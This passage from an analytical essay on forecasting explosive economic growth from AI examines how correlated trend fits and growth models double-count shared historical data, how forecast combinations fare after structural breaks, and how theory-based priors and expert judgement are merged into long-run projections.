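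Recent AI evidence has some bearing on *m*. In November 2026, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he had updated strongly towards earlier arrival but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating once AI fully automates AI research. An explosion depends on whether AI's improvement of itself speeds up over time even with a fixed amount of computing power. If it does, AI is more likely to learn soon to automate physical work as well. We would still not know whether regulation, energy or the remaining human tasks hold back output, which *b* covers.

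The arrival date also affects *m*, although the formula treats the two as separate. In the small growth model described earlier, an economy that jumps to 6% growth when machines take over, with no further boost, needs another 67 years to reach 30%. It would reach 30% by 2100 if machines took over by 2033, but not if they took over in 2050. Davidson considered his 2080 cut-off conservative because he expected explosive growth within years of a virtual worker. On that view, an earlier date has little effect on *m*.

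A higher *q* also changes the probabilities of the outcomes other than explosive growth. In Davidson's full calculation, if a bottleneck stops explosive growth, there is an 80% chance that it does so only after growth in income per head has passed 5% a year. Assuming that growth stays near its recent rate if the bottleneck comes earlier, increasing *q* from 45% to 95% raises the chance of growth above 5% but short of explosive from 7% to 15%. It lowers the chance of steady growth from 24% to 12% and the chance of slowing growth from 41% to 16%.

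## Trend fits and growth models that share the same data

Similar forecasts from a trend fit and a growth model justify more confidence in both only if the two rest on different evidence. Most trend fits and growth models of the world economy use the same few historical series, so treating their agreement as confirmation may count the same evidence twice.

### What a second forecast is worth

Suppose two forecasters each start by giving explosive growth a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then studies some evidence and moves to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, which triples their odds. If they studied independent evidence, someone who knows all of it should triple the original odds twice, which gives even odds, or 50%. If they studied the same evidence, that person should triple the odds only once, which gives 25%. Dietrich notes in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that a group learns no more from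 several people observing exactly the same information than from one person observing it. Averaging the two forecasts' probabilities or log odds gives 25% in both cases.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that *k* forecasts of the same quantity are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

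(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The average of *n* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This *n* is the effective number of forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation ρ of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more forecasts hardly helps, because *n* can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

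The effective number also gives the right answer for odds if the errors follow bell curves. In the example, each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 3, so the combined evidence multiplies them by 3^*n*. The table shows the results when every forecaster started at 10% and moved to 25%:

| Correlation | Effective number, two forecasts | Combined probability | Effective number, five forecasts | Combined probability |
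|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 5 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 41% | 2.78 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 32% | 1.67 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 27% | 1.19 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.8 between forecast errors is realistic for economists. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimate it at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of American growth up to four quarters ahead. Averaging five forecasters cuts the squared error by only 13–16% compared with a single forecaster, and averaging fifteen cuts it by 15–19%. They attribute the correlation to overlapping information. Some of it must also come from events that nobody foresaw, since even forecasters with separate data would all have missed the 2020 pandemic. So a high correlation between errors doesn't by itself show how much data the forecasters share.

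### Which data feed which forecast

Long-run estimates of world output start from population figures. Roodman takes his mostly from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, as does Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer's growth model predicts that, for most of history, doubling the population also doubled its growth rate. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) takes its population figures from Kremer. Roodman says the published version of Charles Jones's model goes further than any other of its kind in matching historical data.

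De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, also used Kremer's figures. De Long's table has the same number as Jones's for every year that Jones lists between 25,000 BCE and 1200 CE.

Estimates of ancient income per head add little information beyond the population estimates. De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. He used this relationship to estimate ancient income from ancient population growth. Roodman fixes income at a few dates and assumes that it moved with population in between. In both series, GWP before the year 1 is therefore mostly a rescaled population estimate.

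As a robustness check, Roodman replaced his own series with De Long's, ending both in 2000. His estimate of the exponent *B* fell only from 0.595 to 0.517. But the two series rest largely on the same population figures, which weakens the check because it mainly tests the income estimates.

The power law and the growth models also share an equation. Roodman based his curve on models by Kremer and the economist Ronald Lee, in which output feeds back into population and technology. He reduced several such equations to one that contains only GWP. Giving separate weights to the power law and Kremer's model therefore means weighting two versions of the same idea, which rely on much the same historical data.

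| Data | Trend fits | Growth models | Expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population before 1900 | Power law, growth multipliers | Kremer, Jones | Davidson's 30% |
| World income per head before 1900 | Power law, growth multipliers | Jones | Davidson's 30% |
| Income per head since 1900 | Fits with a fixed average | Semi-endogenous models | Christensen's survey, Davidson's 30% |
| Technology of five isolated regions in 1500 | None | Kremer | Davidson's 30% |
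| Cost of computing | None | Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers | Cotra's arrival dates |

The modern record has the same problem. Fits that assume a fixed average growth rate estimate that rate directly from income since 1900. Economists developed semi-endogenous models to explain why income grew steadily while the number of researchers rose. The usual figure for the returns to research, 0.32, comes from American data for 1930 to 2015, and is roughly the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort. Multiplying it by the same growth in research effort gives back the productivity growth used in the estimate, so the model's agreement with the fixed average is a matter of arithmetic.

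Expert opinions draw on all these sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) derives the correlation between two experts from the information available to them and the weight each gives it. Suppose two forecasters both use the long record and the modern record, and the two records are unrelated and equally variable. If one puts two-thirds of the weight on the long record and the other puts two-thirds on the modern one, the formula still gives their opinions a correlation of 0.8. The paper cites studies that found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts in economic modelling.

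Growth forecasters also read one another's drafts. Roodman thanks Davidson, Garfinkel and Charles Jones for comments on his paper, and Davidson thanks Roodman, Garfinkel, Jones and Cotra for comments on his report. The comments probably improved both works, but they make the conclusions less independent.

### What a model adds to a trend it explains

A trend with an explanation is worth more than a trend without one, even if both use the same data, but not because the model fits the trend. Economists who set out to explain a series will revise a model until it matches, so a match is likely whether or not the mechanism is right. For example, a feedback from output to population explains why growth accelerated before 1900, but it also implies that growth should have kept accelerating. Later models added a reason for people to have fewer children as the economy matured, so steady growth since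 1900 is weak evidence for them.

A growth model does add a condition for the trend to continue. Davidson asks whether growth models give any reason, beyond the data, to extend a trend. For the long record, his answer depends on AI, because machines that could do people's work could restore the feedback from output to labour that ended around 1880. In his formula, the probability of explosive growth rises from 28% to 57% if the chance that such machines arrive in time rises from 45% to 95%. A forecaster who reached 28% from the curve alone could not use news about AI to update that figure.

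A model can also predict data that weren't used to fit the trend. Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions is the best example, because the GWP series contains nothing about their technology in 1500. If his theory made the match between technology and early population certain, and the only alternative were chance, with a 1 in 120 probability of a match, the result would multiply the odds on the theory by 120. If the alternative were instead an explanation that gave the match a 10% chance, such as better crops and animals in the larger regions, the result would multiply the odds by only 10. Even that is more evidence than another curve fitted to the world total could add.

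Theory can show that a trend is fragile even when the data look stable. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models produces constant growth only if some parameter has an exact value. If the parameter is slightly off, growth speeds up or dies away. This made Davidson more inclined to see the steady growth since 1900 as temporary. An exception is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep diluting research spending, which holds growth steady without requiring an exact value. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which Davidson finds hard to reconcile with the concentration of many markets. Since growth could either rise or fall, the argument about exact values is a reason to widen a forecast based on the modern record, not to raise it.

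### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to list the datasets behind each forecast and count each one once. Suppose both forecasters in the opening example doubled their odds because of the long record, and each then multiplied their odds by 1.5 because of separate evidence. The combined odds are 1/9 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

Davidson comes close to following this rule with his 30% figure, because he uses the long record mainly to weight growth theories and gives no trend fit a separate weight. Adding the power law as a separate component would count the long record twice.

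This method is difficult because forecasters seldom report how much each dataset influenced their forecasts, and datasets that look separate may share sources. HYDE, a population database used by climate researchers, is an example. Roodman found that its figures for the distant past come from McEvedy and Jones and two other compilations, one of which appears to copy a fourth. He left out HYDE's population figures because interpolating between old estimates adds data points without adding information. He also considered fitting the power law to separate regions before 1500, which could have given independent tests, but Eurasia makes up most of the world total, and the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain.

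A forecaster can instead estimate a model's parameters from evidence other than total output. For example, they can estimate the returns to research from studies of firms or industries, and the cost of running AI from prices. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for digital workers uses prices this way, so it overlaps less with the historical fits than most growth models do. But this kind of evidence is further removed from the growth being forecast. A study of one firm's research, for instance, leaves out what other firms learn from it, so its estimate may be too low for the whole economy.

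Aggregate estimates also depend on how research spending is measured. Roodman recalculated the returns to research from the same American data, measuring spending in consumer prices instead of the wages of skilled workers, and the estimate fell from 0.32 to 0.25. In the small growth model described earlier, the lower estimate raises the value of *a* needed for acceleration from 0.68 to 0.75.

Another remedy is to include the dependence in the calculation, as Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, and Clemen and Winkler do. This uses all the forecasts without counting their shared evidence in full each time. However, someone has to supply the correlation, ρ, and the result is sensitive to it. In the table above, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the combined probability of five forecasts from 70% to 29%. There are no past errors from which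 to estimate ρ for growth over 80 years. Even where some data exist, estimating correlation and skill adds error, which may explain why simpler methods often do better, according to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*.

Grouping related forecasts before weighting them needs no estimate of ρ. It also suits rival models in a linear pool, where overlap matters because each extra version of a model takes a share of the weight. For example, the power law gives explosive growth by 2100 a chance of about 90%, the growth multipliers about 50%, and the fits to data since 1900 practically zero. Their equally weighted average is 47%. If the first two, which are both fits to the long record, form one group and the modern fits another, the average is 35%. Adding another fit to the long record that also gives 90% would raise the ungrouped average to 58% and the grouped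 one only to 38%.

When models are grouped by the data they share, the forecast depends on how the forecaster draws the groups. The power law and the growth multipliers use the same data but treat recent growth very differently, so putting them in one group hides their disagreement. An idea-based model that explains the data behind both groups belongs in both. The forecaster must also choose the groups' weights, and an equal split is as much a judgement as any other. Grouping does stop the forecast from rising merely because more people have fitted curves to the same 12,000 years of data.

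## Combination as protection against a break in the trend

Forecasters often defend combining forecasts as insurance. If AI causes a structural break, a forecast based only on the old trend will miss badly, but a combination keeps some weight on a model that allows for the break. Averaging reduces the error in some cases, but only if at least one component forecast does well after the break.

### The error of an average

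For point forecasts, the size of the protection follows from an identity. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₙ be the forecasts, *f̄* their average and *y* the actual outcome. Then

(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The squared error of an average of forecasts equals their average squared error minus their variance. Variance is never negative, so averaging does at least as well, in expected squared error, as picking one forecast at random, though it can do worse than the best forecast.

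Suppose a trend fit forecasts growth of 2% and a growth model forecasts 30%. These are the squared errors if one of them turns out to be right:

| Forecast | If growth is 2% | If growth is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Trend fit, 2% | 0 | 784 |
| Growth model, 30% | 784 | 0 |
| Equal average, 16% | 196 | 196 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1, 4.8% | 7.8 | 635 |

Whether growth turns out to be 2% or 30%, the two forecasts have an average squared error of 392. Each is 14 points from their average, so the spread is 14² = 196, and the equal average has a squared error of 392 − 196 = 196. If growth ends up anywhere between 2% and 30%, the equal average misses by at most 14 points, whereas relying on the wrong model can miss by as much as 28.

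The gain from averaging the two models depends on squaring the errors. The average misses by 14 points whichever model is right. Someone who chose one model by tossing a coin would miss by 0 or 28 points, which is also 14 on average. Averaging is therefore better only for a forecaster who thinks one miss of 28 points is worse than two misses of 14.

With a weight of 0.9 on the trend fit and 0.1 on the growth model, the combined forecast is 4.8%. This is 2.8 percentage points too high if the trend fit is right and 25.2 points too low if the growth model is right. In the second case, giving the growth model a 10% weight reduces the error by only 10% compared with ignoring it.

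Let *p* be the probability that the growth model is right, and assume that one of the two forecasts is right. Giving the growth model a weight of *w* then lowers the expected squared error, compared with using the trend fit alone, whenever *p* is above *w*/2. A 10% weight helps if *p* is above 5%, and an equal weight helps if *p* is above 25%. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error is *p* itself, so a forecaster who wants protection against a break in the trend still has to estimate how likely the break is.

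However, neither model predicts growth of 16% or 4.8%. Pooling the distributions avoids this problem. Suppose each model's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a weight of 0.9 on the trend and 0.1 on the growth model, the linear pool gives 30% growth a tenth of the density that the growth model gives it. A single bell curve of the same width centred on 4.8% gives it about 1/330,000 of that model's density. Readers can also see from the pool that there is a small chance of very fast growth, which they can't see from the figure of 4.8% alone.

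### How averages have done after breaks

The theory behind the insurance claim comes largely from Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. They study a world in which every model is wrong in some way and the averages of economic variables sometimes jump. In their simulations, the outcome depends on two variables, and each of two models includes only one of them. One variable then jumps by two standard deviations in the period that the models are forecasting. These are the mean squared errors, with weights estimated from the 20 observations before the forecast:

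| Case | First model | Second model | Equal average | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Jump, models miss in opposite directions | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Jump, models miss in the same direction | 6.52 | 4.65 | 5.38 | 4.13 |

When the models miss in opposite directions, the jump raises each model's error at least fivefold but hardly changes the error of their average. The estimated weights are slightly more accurate than equal weights when there is no jump, but less accurate after one because they are fitted to the period before it. When both models miss in the same direction, the average is less accurate than the second model alone.

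Hendry and Clements also show how an average can beat each of its components over many forecasts. If breaks affect different variables at different times, each model is sometimes the best and sometimes the worst, while the average is never the worst. This argument depends on repeated breaks, and a change to explosive growth would probably happen only once.

If a break comes after forecasters publish, Hendry and Clements expect all methods to fail, usually in the same direction, and averaging makes no difference. A forecast for 2100 is exposed to every break between now and then.

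A smaller example uses Bates and Granger's data on the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. For 1950 to 1965, a straight-line trend had a total squared error of 263.3 and an exponential trend had 84.4. A mixture with a 16% weight on the straight line had 78.8, although that weight was chosen with hindsight. The mixture did better because the straight line forecast too little on average and the exponential too much. But adding the exponential trend's average past error to each new forecast lowered its total to 77.0, and after that correction no mixture did better. Forecasting the change from the latest figure, instead of the level, lowered it to 59.0. After a break, restarting from the latest data can therefore work better than combining. Davidson's growth-multiplier model does something similar by starting from the world's actual growth rate.

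A second test comes from *Forecast combinations*, a 2010 chapter by Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann. It suggests that surveys could protect against breaks because people can react to news, such as a planned policy change, before it affects the data. For 14 American economic series and four horizons between 1989 and 2006, the plain average of a survey of professional forecasters beat every statistical model in 36 of 56 cases. Combining the survey with the statistical models usually improved on the models alone, but did not reliably improve on the survey alone.

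Aiolfi and colleagues then simulated economies with and without breaks. The simulations without breaks did not reproduce how well combinations do in real data, and adding breaks brought the results only modestly closer. Breaks are therefore part of the reason combinations work, but probably not most of it. Timmermann's 2006 chapter, also called *Forecast combinations*, likewise treats breaks as one of several causes, alongside how accurate the models are and how closely their errors are correlated. Stock and Watson's finding that the simplest weights did best is consistent with either explanation.

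Averaged forecasts did poorly in the largest recent breaks. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares the Federal Reserve's forecasts and the average of professional forecasters with actual US economic outcomes. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007 but badly underestimated the fall in output in the recession that followed. Both also underestimated inflation in the 1970s and then overestimated it for two decades.

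Federal Reserve policymakers' projections show the size of such misses. In October 2007 most of them expected growth of 1.8–2.5% in 2008, but output fell by more than 2%. In December 2019 their median forecast for growth in 2020 was 2.0%, but output shrank. In December 2020 their median forecast for inflation in 2021 was 1.8%, but it exceeded 5%.

The identity explains why combining the forecasts did not help. Suppose two people had forecast inflation of 1.5% and 2.1% for a year in which it reached 5.5%. Their average squared error is 13.8 and the spread is 0.09, so averaging the forecasts removes less than 1% of the squared error.

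### Which forecasts provide the insurance

An average of point forecasts always lies within the range of its components. Suppose a forecaster averages ten fits to data since 1900, which give growth rates between 1.5% and 2.5%. If growth reaches 30%, the average misses by at least 27.5 points, just as each fit does. Pooling their probabilities doesn't help either, since each fit gives explosive growth a negligible chance at most. The 2022 review *Forecast combinations* says more generally that combining is unlikely to improve accuracy if the components use much the same information and similar methods.

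Suppose the forecaster adds a growth model that predicts 30%. The equal average of the eleven forecasts rises from about 2% to 4.5%, but the median stays near 2%. Forecasters often use medians or drop the highest and lowest forecasts, as Hendry and Clements suggest, to keep one bad forecast from distorting the result. Here the extreme forecast is the only one that protects against a break in the trend, and both methods remove nearly all of its effect. A forecaster should exclude a growth model only if its assumptions are faulty, not merely because it disagrees with the other forecasts.

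A model's failure to improve past forecasts is a weak reason to drop it. Hendry and Clements show that a forecast can add nothing to a better one before a break in the trend, yet become the best forecast afterwards. Methods that estimate weights from past data would often have given that forecast a weight of zero.

Each component protects only against the breaks it allows for. A growth model of full automation covers a jump in growth caused by AI but not a slowdown caused by a shrinking population, which Davidson in 2021 considered the most likely outcome. If growth fell to 0.5%, the 2% trend would miss by 1.5 percentage points, but the 4.8% combination would miss by 4.3. To protect against a slowdown, the combination needs a component that predicts one, such as a semi-endogenous model in which the number of researchers stops growing.

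Combining historical trends would not have protected a forecast against the speedup of the nineteenth century. A fixed average growth rate would have been even further below actual growth than Roodman's power law, so averaging the two would have been less accurate than using the power law alone.

### Weights that adapt

Forecasters can also let the weights change as evidence comes in. Two common methods weight each model by the inverse of its mean squared error. A rolling window uses only the errors of the last few years, while discounting uses all errors but gives older ones less weight. Rossi also describes weights that switch between regimes or drift at random.

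Rossi (2013) explains in *Advances in Forecasting Under Instability* that fixed weights can be a problem because several economic predictors have substantial power only sporadically. Which ones work can depend on the state of the economy, and Rossi reports research showing that the predictors that would have helped around the 2008 crisis differed from those that help in normal times.

To see how fast these methods react, suppose that a trend fit has forecast 3% growth every year and a growth model has forecast 30%, with random yearly shocks of 1.5 points. Growth has been 3% for decades and then jumps to 30%. The table shows the weight on the growth model:

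| Years of 30% growth so far | Three-year window | Ten-year window | Discount of 10% a year | Size of economy (before the jump = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 33% | 10% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 19% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 30% | 27% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 50% | 41% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 65% | 13.8 |

After one year of 30% growth, the forecast with a ten-year window is still 5.8% for the next year. By the time this method gives the growth model half the weight, the economy is almost four times its size before the break. A forecaster who expected each year to be like the last would have predicted 30% growth after that first year.

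The three-year window reacts much faster but estimates the weights from only three observations, so chance events would move the weights back and forth when the models forecast similar growth rates. No method based on yearly data would react in time to a growth mode like the one Hanson describes, which could overtake the rest of the economy in 20 weeks.

The table also assumes that the growth model has been forecasting 30% all along, which no sensible growth model would do. If its forecasts had matched the trend fit until machines could do most work, the weights would have stayed near one half until the jump. Measuring what AI can do would warn the forecaster earlier than measuring output. Rossi describes some newer methods that correct forecasts, or choose which data to use, by looking for past periods that resemble the present, but there has been no past period of full automation.

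A simpler method is to fit the same model to several windows of past data and average the results, which Rossi reports has worked well. For world growth, this would mean averaging fits to data starting in, say, 1900, 1800 and 10,000 BCE. Only the fits to the older data would allow for faster growth, so the result depends on how many of them the forecaster includes.

Adaptive weights are most useful to someone who makes a new forecast every year. They do little for someone who has to decide today how much to spend on preparing for explosive growth, because the data that would change the weights do not exist yet.

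### AI progress and output since 2024

Forecasters of AI progress also faced a break in the trend when progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the earlier one, but the faster trend continued. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

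His halfway forecasts have the same weakness as the 16% forecast. They limited the error but described a path that followed neither trend. Giving each trend a 50% chance would have shown readers that much faster progress was as likely as the alternative.

Averaging across people would not have helped much either, because nearly all of them forecast too little progress. Todd's two low forecasts were already more bullish than most. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. The over-optimistic forecasts of AI company heads could have moved an average closer to the truth, but not if the forecaster had discarded them as biased.

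The forecasting record is better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Frequent measurement also let forecasters adapt. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. New AI benchmark results arrive every few weeks, so he had far more evidence in a year than yearly GWP figures provide.

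These errors matter for growth forecasts mostly through the probability that advanced AI arrives in time. Several groups underestimated how much AI would improve over 18 months, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI may need more time to affect output, or the remaining human tasks may hold output back, and his scores are consistent with either explanation.

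The best current estimate of the effect on output is also small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment.

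Furman's estimate counts spending but not any productivity gains from using AI. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find only small effects on productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI, and report that most firms use AI little or not at all.

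The 0.3% also understates the effect on GWP, because the imported equipment counts as output in the countries that make it. Furman's model uses relationships estimated from past decades, so it would not capture a change in how the economy works. He describes it as one of several models needed for a full answer.

These results are evidence against forecasts that current AI would already have raised growth sharply. They are much weaker evidence against growth models of full automation, which predict ordinary growth while most firms hardly use AI. Even the 0.6% figure that includes the stock market boom amounts to only about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over a little more than two years. Ordinary shocks move American growth by 1.5 to 2 points a year, so adaptive weights based on GDP would barely have changed in response to the AI boom so far.

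## Building theory and data into a single model

All the methods so far combine finished forecasts, and the review *Forecast combinations* covers only this case. To produce a single forecast from the start, a forecaster can also use theory while estimating a statistical model. Macroeconomists have done this for short-run forecasts, and the closest long-run example comes from research on climate change.

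### Statistical and structural models

A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables at once from the recent past of all of them. For example, a forecaster might predict next quarter's output growth, inflation and interest rate from the last four quarters of all three. With a constant, each of the three equations has 13 coefficients. The forecaster estimates all 39 from data, without economic theory, so a VAR is a kind of trend fit. *Take your model bowling*, an article on forecasting with economic theory, points out that these estimates are imprecise unless the series is very long.

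Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models start from theory instead. They describe households that decide how much to spend, firms that set prices, and a central bank that sets interest rates, all subject to random shocks. Economists use them to explain and predict how economic variables move together over the business cycle (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012, *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*). DSGE models resemble the growth models described earlier, but they cover quarters rather than decades and often take long-run growth as given. Because theory restricts how the variables relate to one another, a small DSGE model of the same three variables needs only 13 parameters in total.

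### Adding artificial observations

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, use theory to supplement the data. A forecaster with *T* real observations simulates λ*T* more from the DSGE model and fits the VAR to both sets together. (This λ is unrelated to the exponent in the research equation of the small growth model.) With 80 real quarters and λ = 0.5, the forecaster would fit the VAR to 80 real and 40 simulated observations.

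An ordinary regression estimates the coefficients as (*X*′*X*)^−1 *X*′*Y*, where *X* holds the past values and *Y* the values to predict. The combined estimate is

Φ = (λ*T* Γ*ₓₓ + *X*′*X*)^−1 (λ*T* Γ*ₓᵧ + *X*′*Y*)

Γ*ₓₓ and Γ*ₓᵧ are the average values of the same products in the DSGE model. Del Negro and Schorfheide calculate them exactly because simulated values would change from one simulation to the next. They also estimate the DSGE model's own parameters, so the data influence the theory as well as the VAR.

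With a single parameter, and if the predictor varies as much in the artificial data as in the real data, the formula reduces to a weighted average:

θ = (λ × θ_model + θ_data) / (1 + λ)

Take the exponent *B*, which measures how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson's estimate from data since 1800 is 0.03, and the small growth model gives 0.2 after full automation. These are the combined estimates:

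| λ | Weight on theory | *B* | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 | About 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.09 | 346 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 261 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.14 | 209 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.20 | 150 |

The weight on theory can be much larger than λ suggests. In a regression, observations far from the average have more influence, and artificial data from an economy growing at 30% would be very far from it. If the predictor's standard deviation were ten times as large in the artificial data as in the real data, a λ of 0.1 would give theory 91% of the weight.

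### Choosing λ by fit

Del Negro and Schorfheide choose λ from the data by treating each value as a separate model and keeping the one with the highest marginal likelihood. The best value was usually about 0.6, which adds 48 artificial observations to 80 real ones, but values between 0.5 and 2 fitted about equally well. Dynare, a software package for such models, can also estimate λ as a parameter with its own prior.

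They then tested the forecasts on 90 quarters from 1975 to 1997, re-estimating the model each time from 80 quarters of data. The table shows how much smaller the forecasts' typical error (the root mean squared error) was than that of a plain VAR and that of a VAR with the "Minnesota prior", which pulls each variable towards a random walk and uses no economic theory.

| Horizon | Output growth: plain VAR | Output growth: Minnesota | Inflation: plain VAR | Inflation: Minnesota | Interest rate: plain VAR | Interest rate: Minnesota |
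|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 17% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 7% | −8% |
| 2 years | 12% | 4% | 11% | 8% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 4 years | 19% | 22% | 13% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, the gain over the plain VAR was large but the gain over the Minnesota prior was tiny. Most of the benefit therefore came from steadying the estimates, which the Minnesota prior did almost as well without any economic theory. Theory mattered more at four years. Del Negro and Schorfheide found that the best λ was higher for longer horizons, because small errors in the coefficients compound as the forecast extends. But accuracy fell once theory had too much weight, and a forecast from theory alone was less accurate than one that combined theory and data.

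These results support using some theory even when it is wrong in detail. However, they come from one DSGE model and three American series, and Del Negro and Schorfheide don't claim that the results generalize. *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Schorfheide and two colleagues, 2004) applies the method to a larger DSGE model with investment and slow-moving wages. It uses λ partly as a diagnostic, tracking how the fit changes as it relaxes the theory's restrictions.

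### Weights that follow financial conditions

A forecaster who uses a single λ assumes that theory is equally useful in every period. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide drop the corresponding assumption for linear pools by using dynamic prediction pools, in which the weight on each model changes over time. The forecaster infers the current weights from how well each model has predicted recently.

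One study combined two DSGE models, one with financial frictions (obstacles to borrowing that get worse in a crisis) and one without. The model with frictions forecast better during financial distress, and the other forecast better in calm periods.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the benefit of letting the weights drift. Suppose that for ten years the calm-period model gives each quarter's outcome 1.1 times the density that the crisis model does. Bayesian model averaging then leaves the crisis model with a weight of 2%. If a crisis begins and the crisis model gives each outcome three times the density that the calm-period model does, the crisis model takes four quarters to get more than half the weight. If the log odds between the models instead shrink by a tenth every quarter, which moves the weights towards equality, the crisis model has 28% of the weight when the crisis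 begins and 56% one quarter later.

A forecaster could likewise let the weight on a growth model depend on how much work AI does. But while the record has both calm and distressed periods to learn from, it has no period of full automation.

### Growth projections to 2300

The social cost of carbon is the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Because the damage lasts for centuries, estimating it requires income projections to 2300. Rennert, Prest, Pizer and co-authors (2021) made such projections in a project led by Resources for the Future, an American research institute. They combined a statistical forecast and expert judgement into one set of growth paths.

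The statistical half is the low-frequency forecast by Müller, Stock and Watson, which consists of 2,000 equally likely paths of income per head for 113 countries. For the other half, ten economists gave percentiles for average income in rich countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The ten included Charles Jones and Pietro Peretto, whose growth models appeared earlier, so theory entered the forecast through the experts' judgement.

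The researchers tested the experts on eleven questions with known answers, and an online appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) gives the scores. Three of the nine economists who took the test scored too low to get any weight, and the other six got weights from 3% to 30%. The test measured how well the experts judged their own uncertainty, not how well they forecast the next century.

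Rennert and colleagues then merged the two halves in two steps:

1. For each target year, they took a weighted average of the experts' distribution and the statistical one. The experts' weight rises in a straight line from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2200, which makes it 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100.
2. They changed the probabilities of the 2,000 paths until the whole set matched those averages. The paths themselves stayed the same.

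Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 paths have average growth above 3%, while the target gives such growth a 4% chance. Each of those 200 paths would count 0.4 times as much as before, and each of the others 1.07 times as much. The method keeps the statistical model's detail about countries and years while changing the overall odds.

Reweighting can't create outcomes that the paths don't contain. If the experts had given explosive growth a 10% chance, the researchers could not have matched it, because the statistical model practically never produces explosive growth. They also trimmed extreme paths, so that none exceeded the fastest growth that any country has sustained over the same length of time, or 5.1% a year if that was higher. A country growing 30% a year would reach the resulting ceiling for 2300 within 53 years. The researchers left out one expert whose forecasts, which included the end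 of civilisation, had pulled the combined distribution towards extreme values.

These choices suited the researchers' purpose, and the experts' range for long-run growth was only −0.6% to 4.4% (1st to 99th percentile). The experts' judgement narrowed the statistical forecast and lowered its median. But the researchers interviewed them in 2019 and 2020, and a forecast of AI-driven growth needs the upper tail that this procedure removes.

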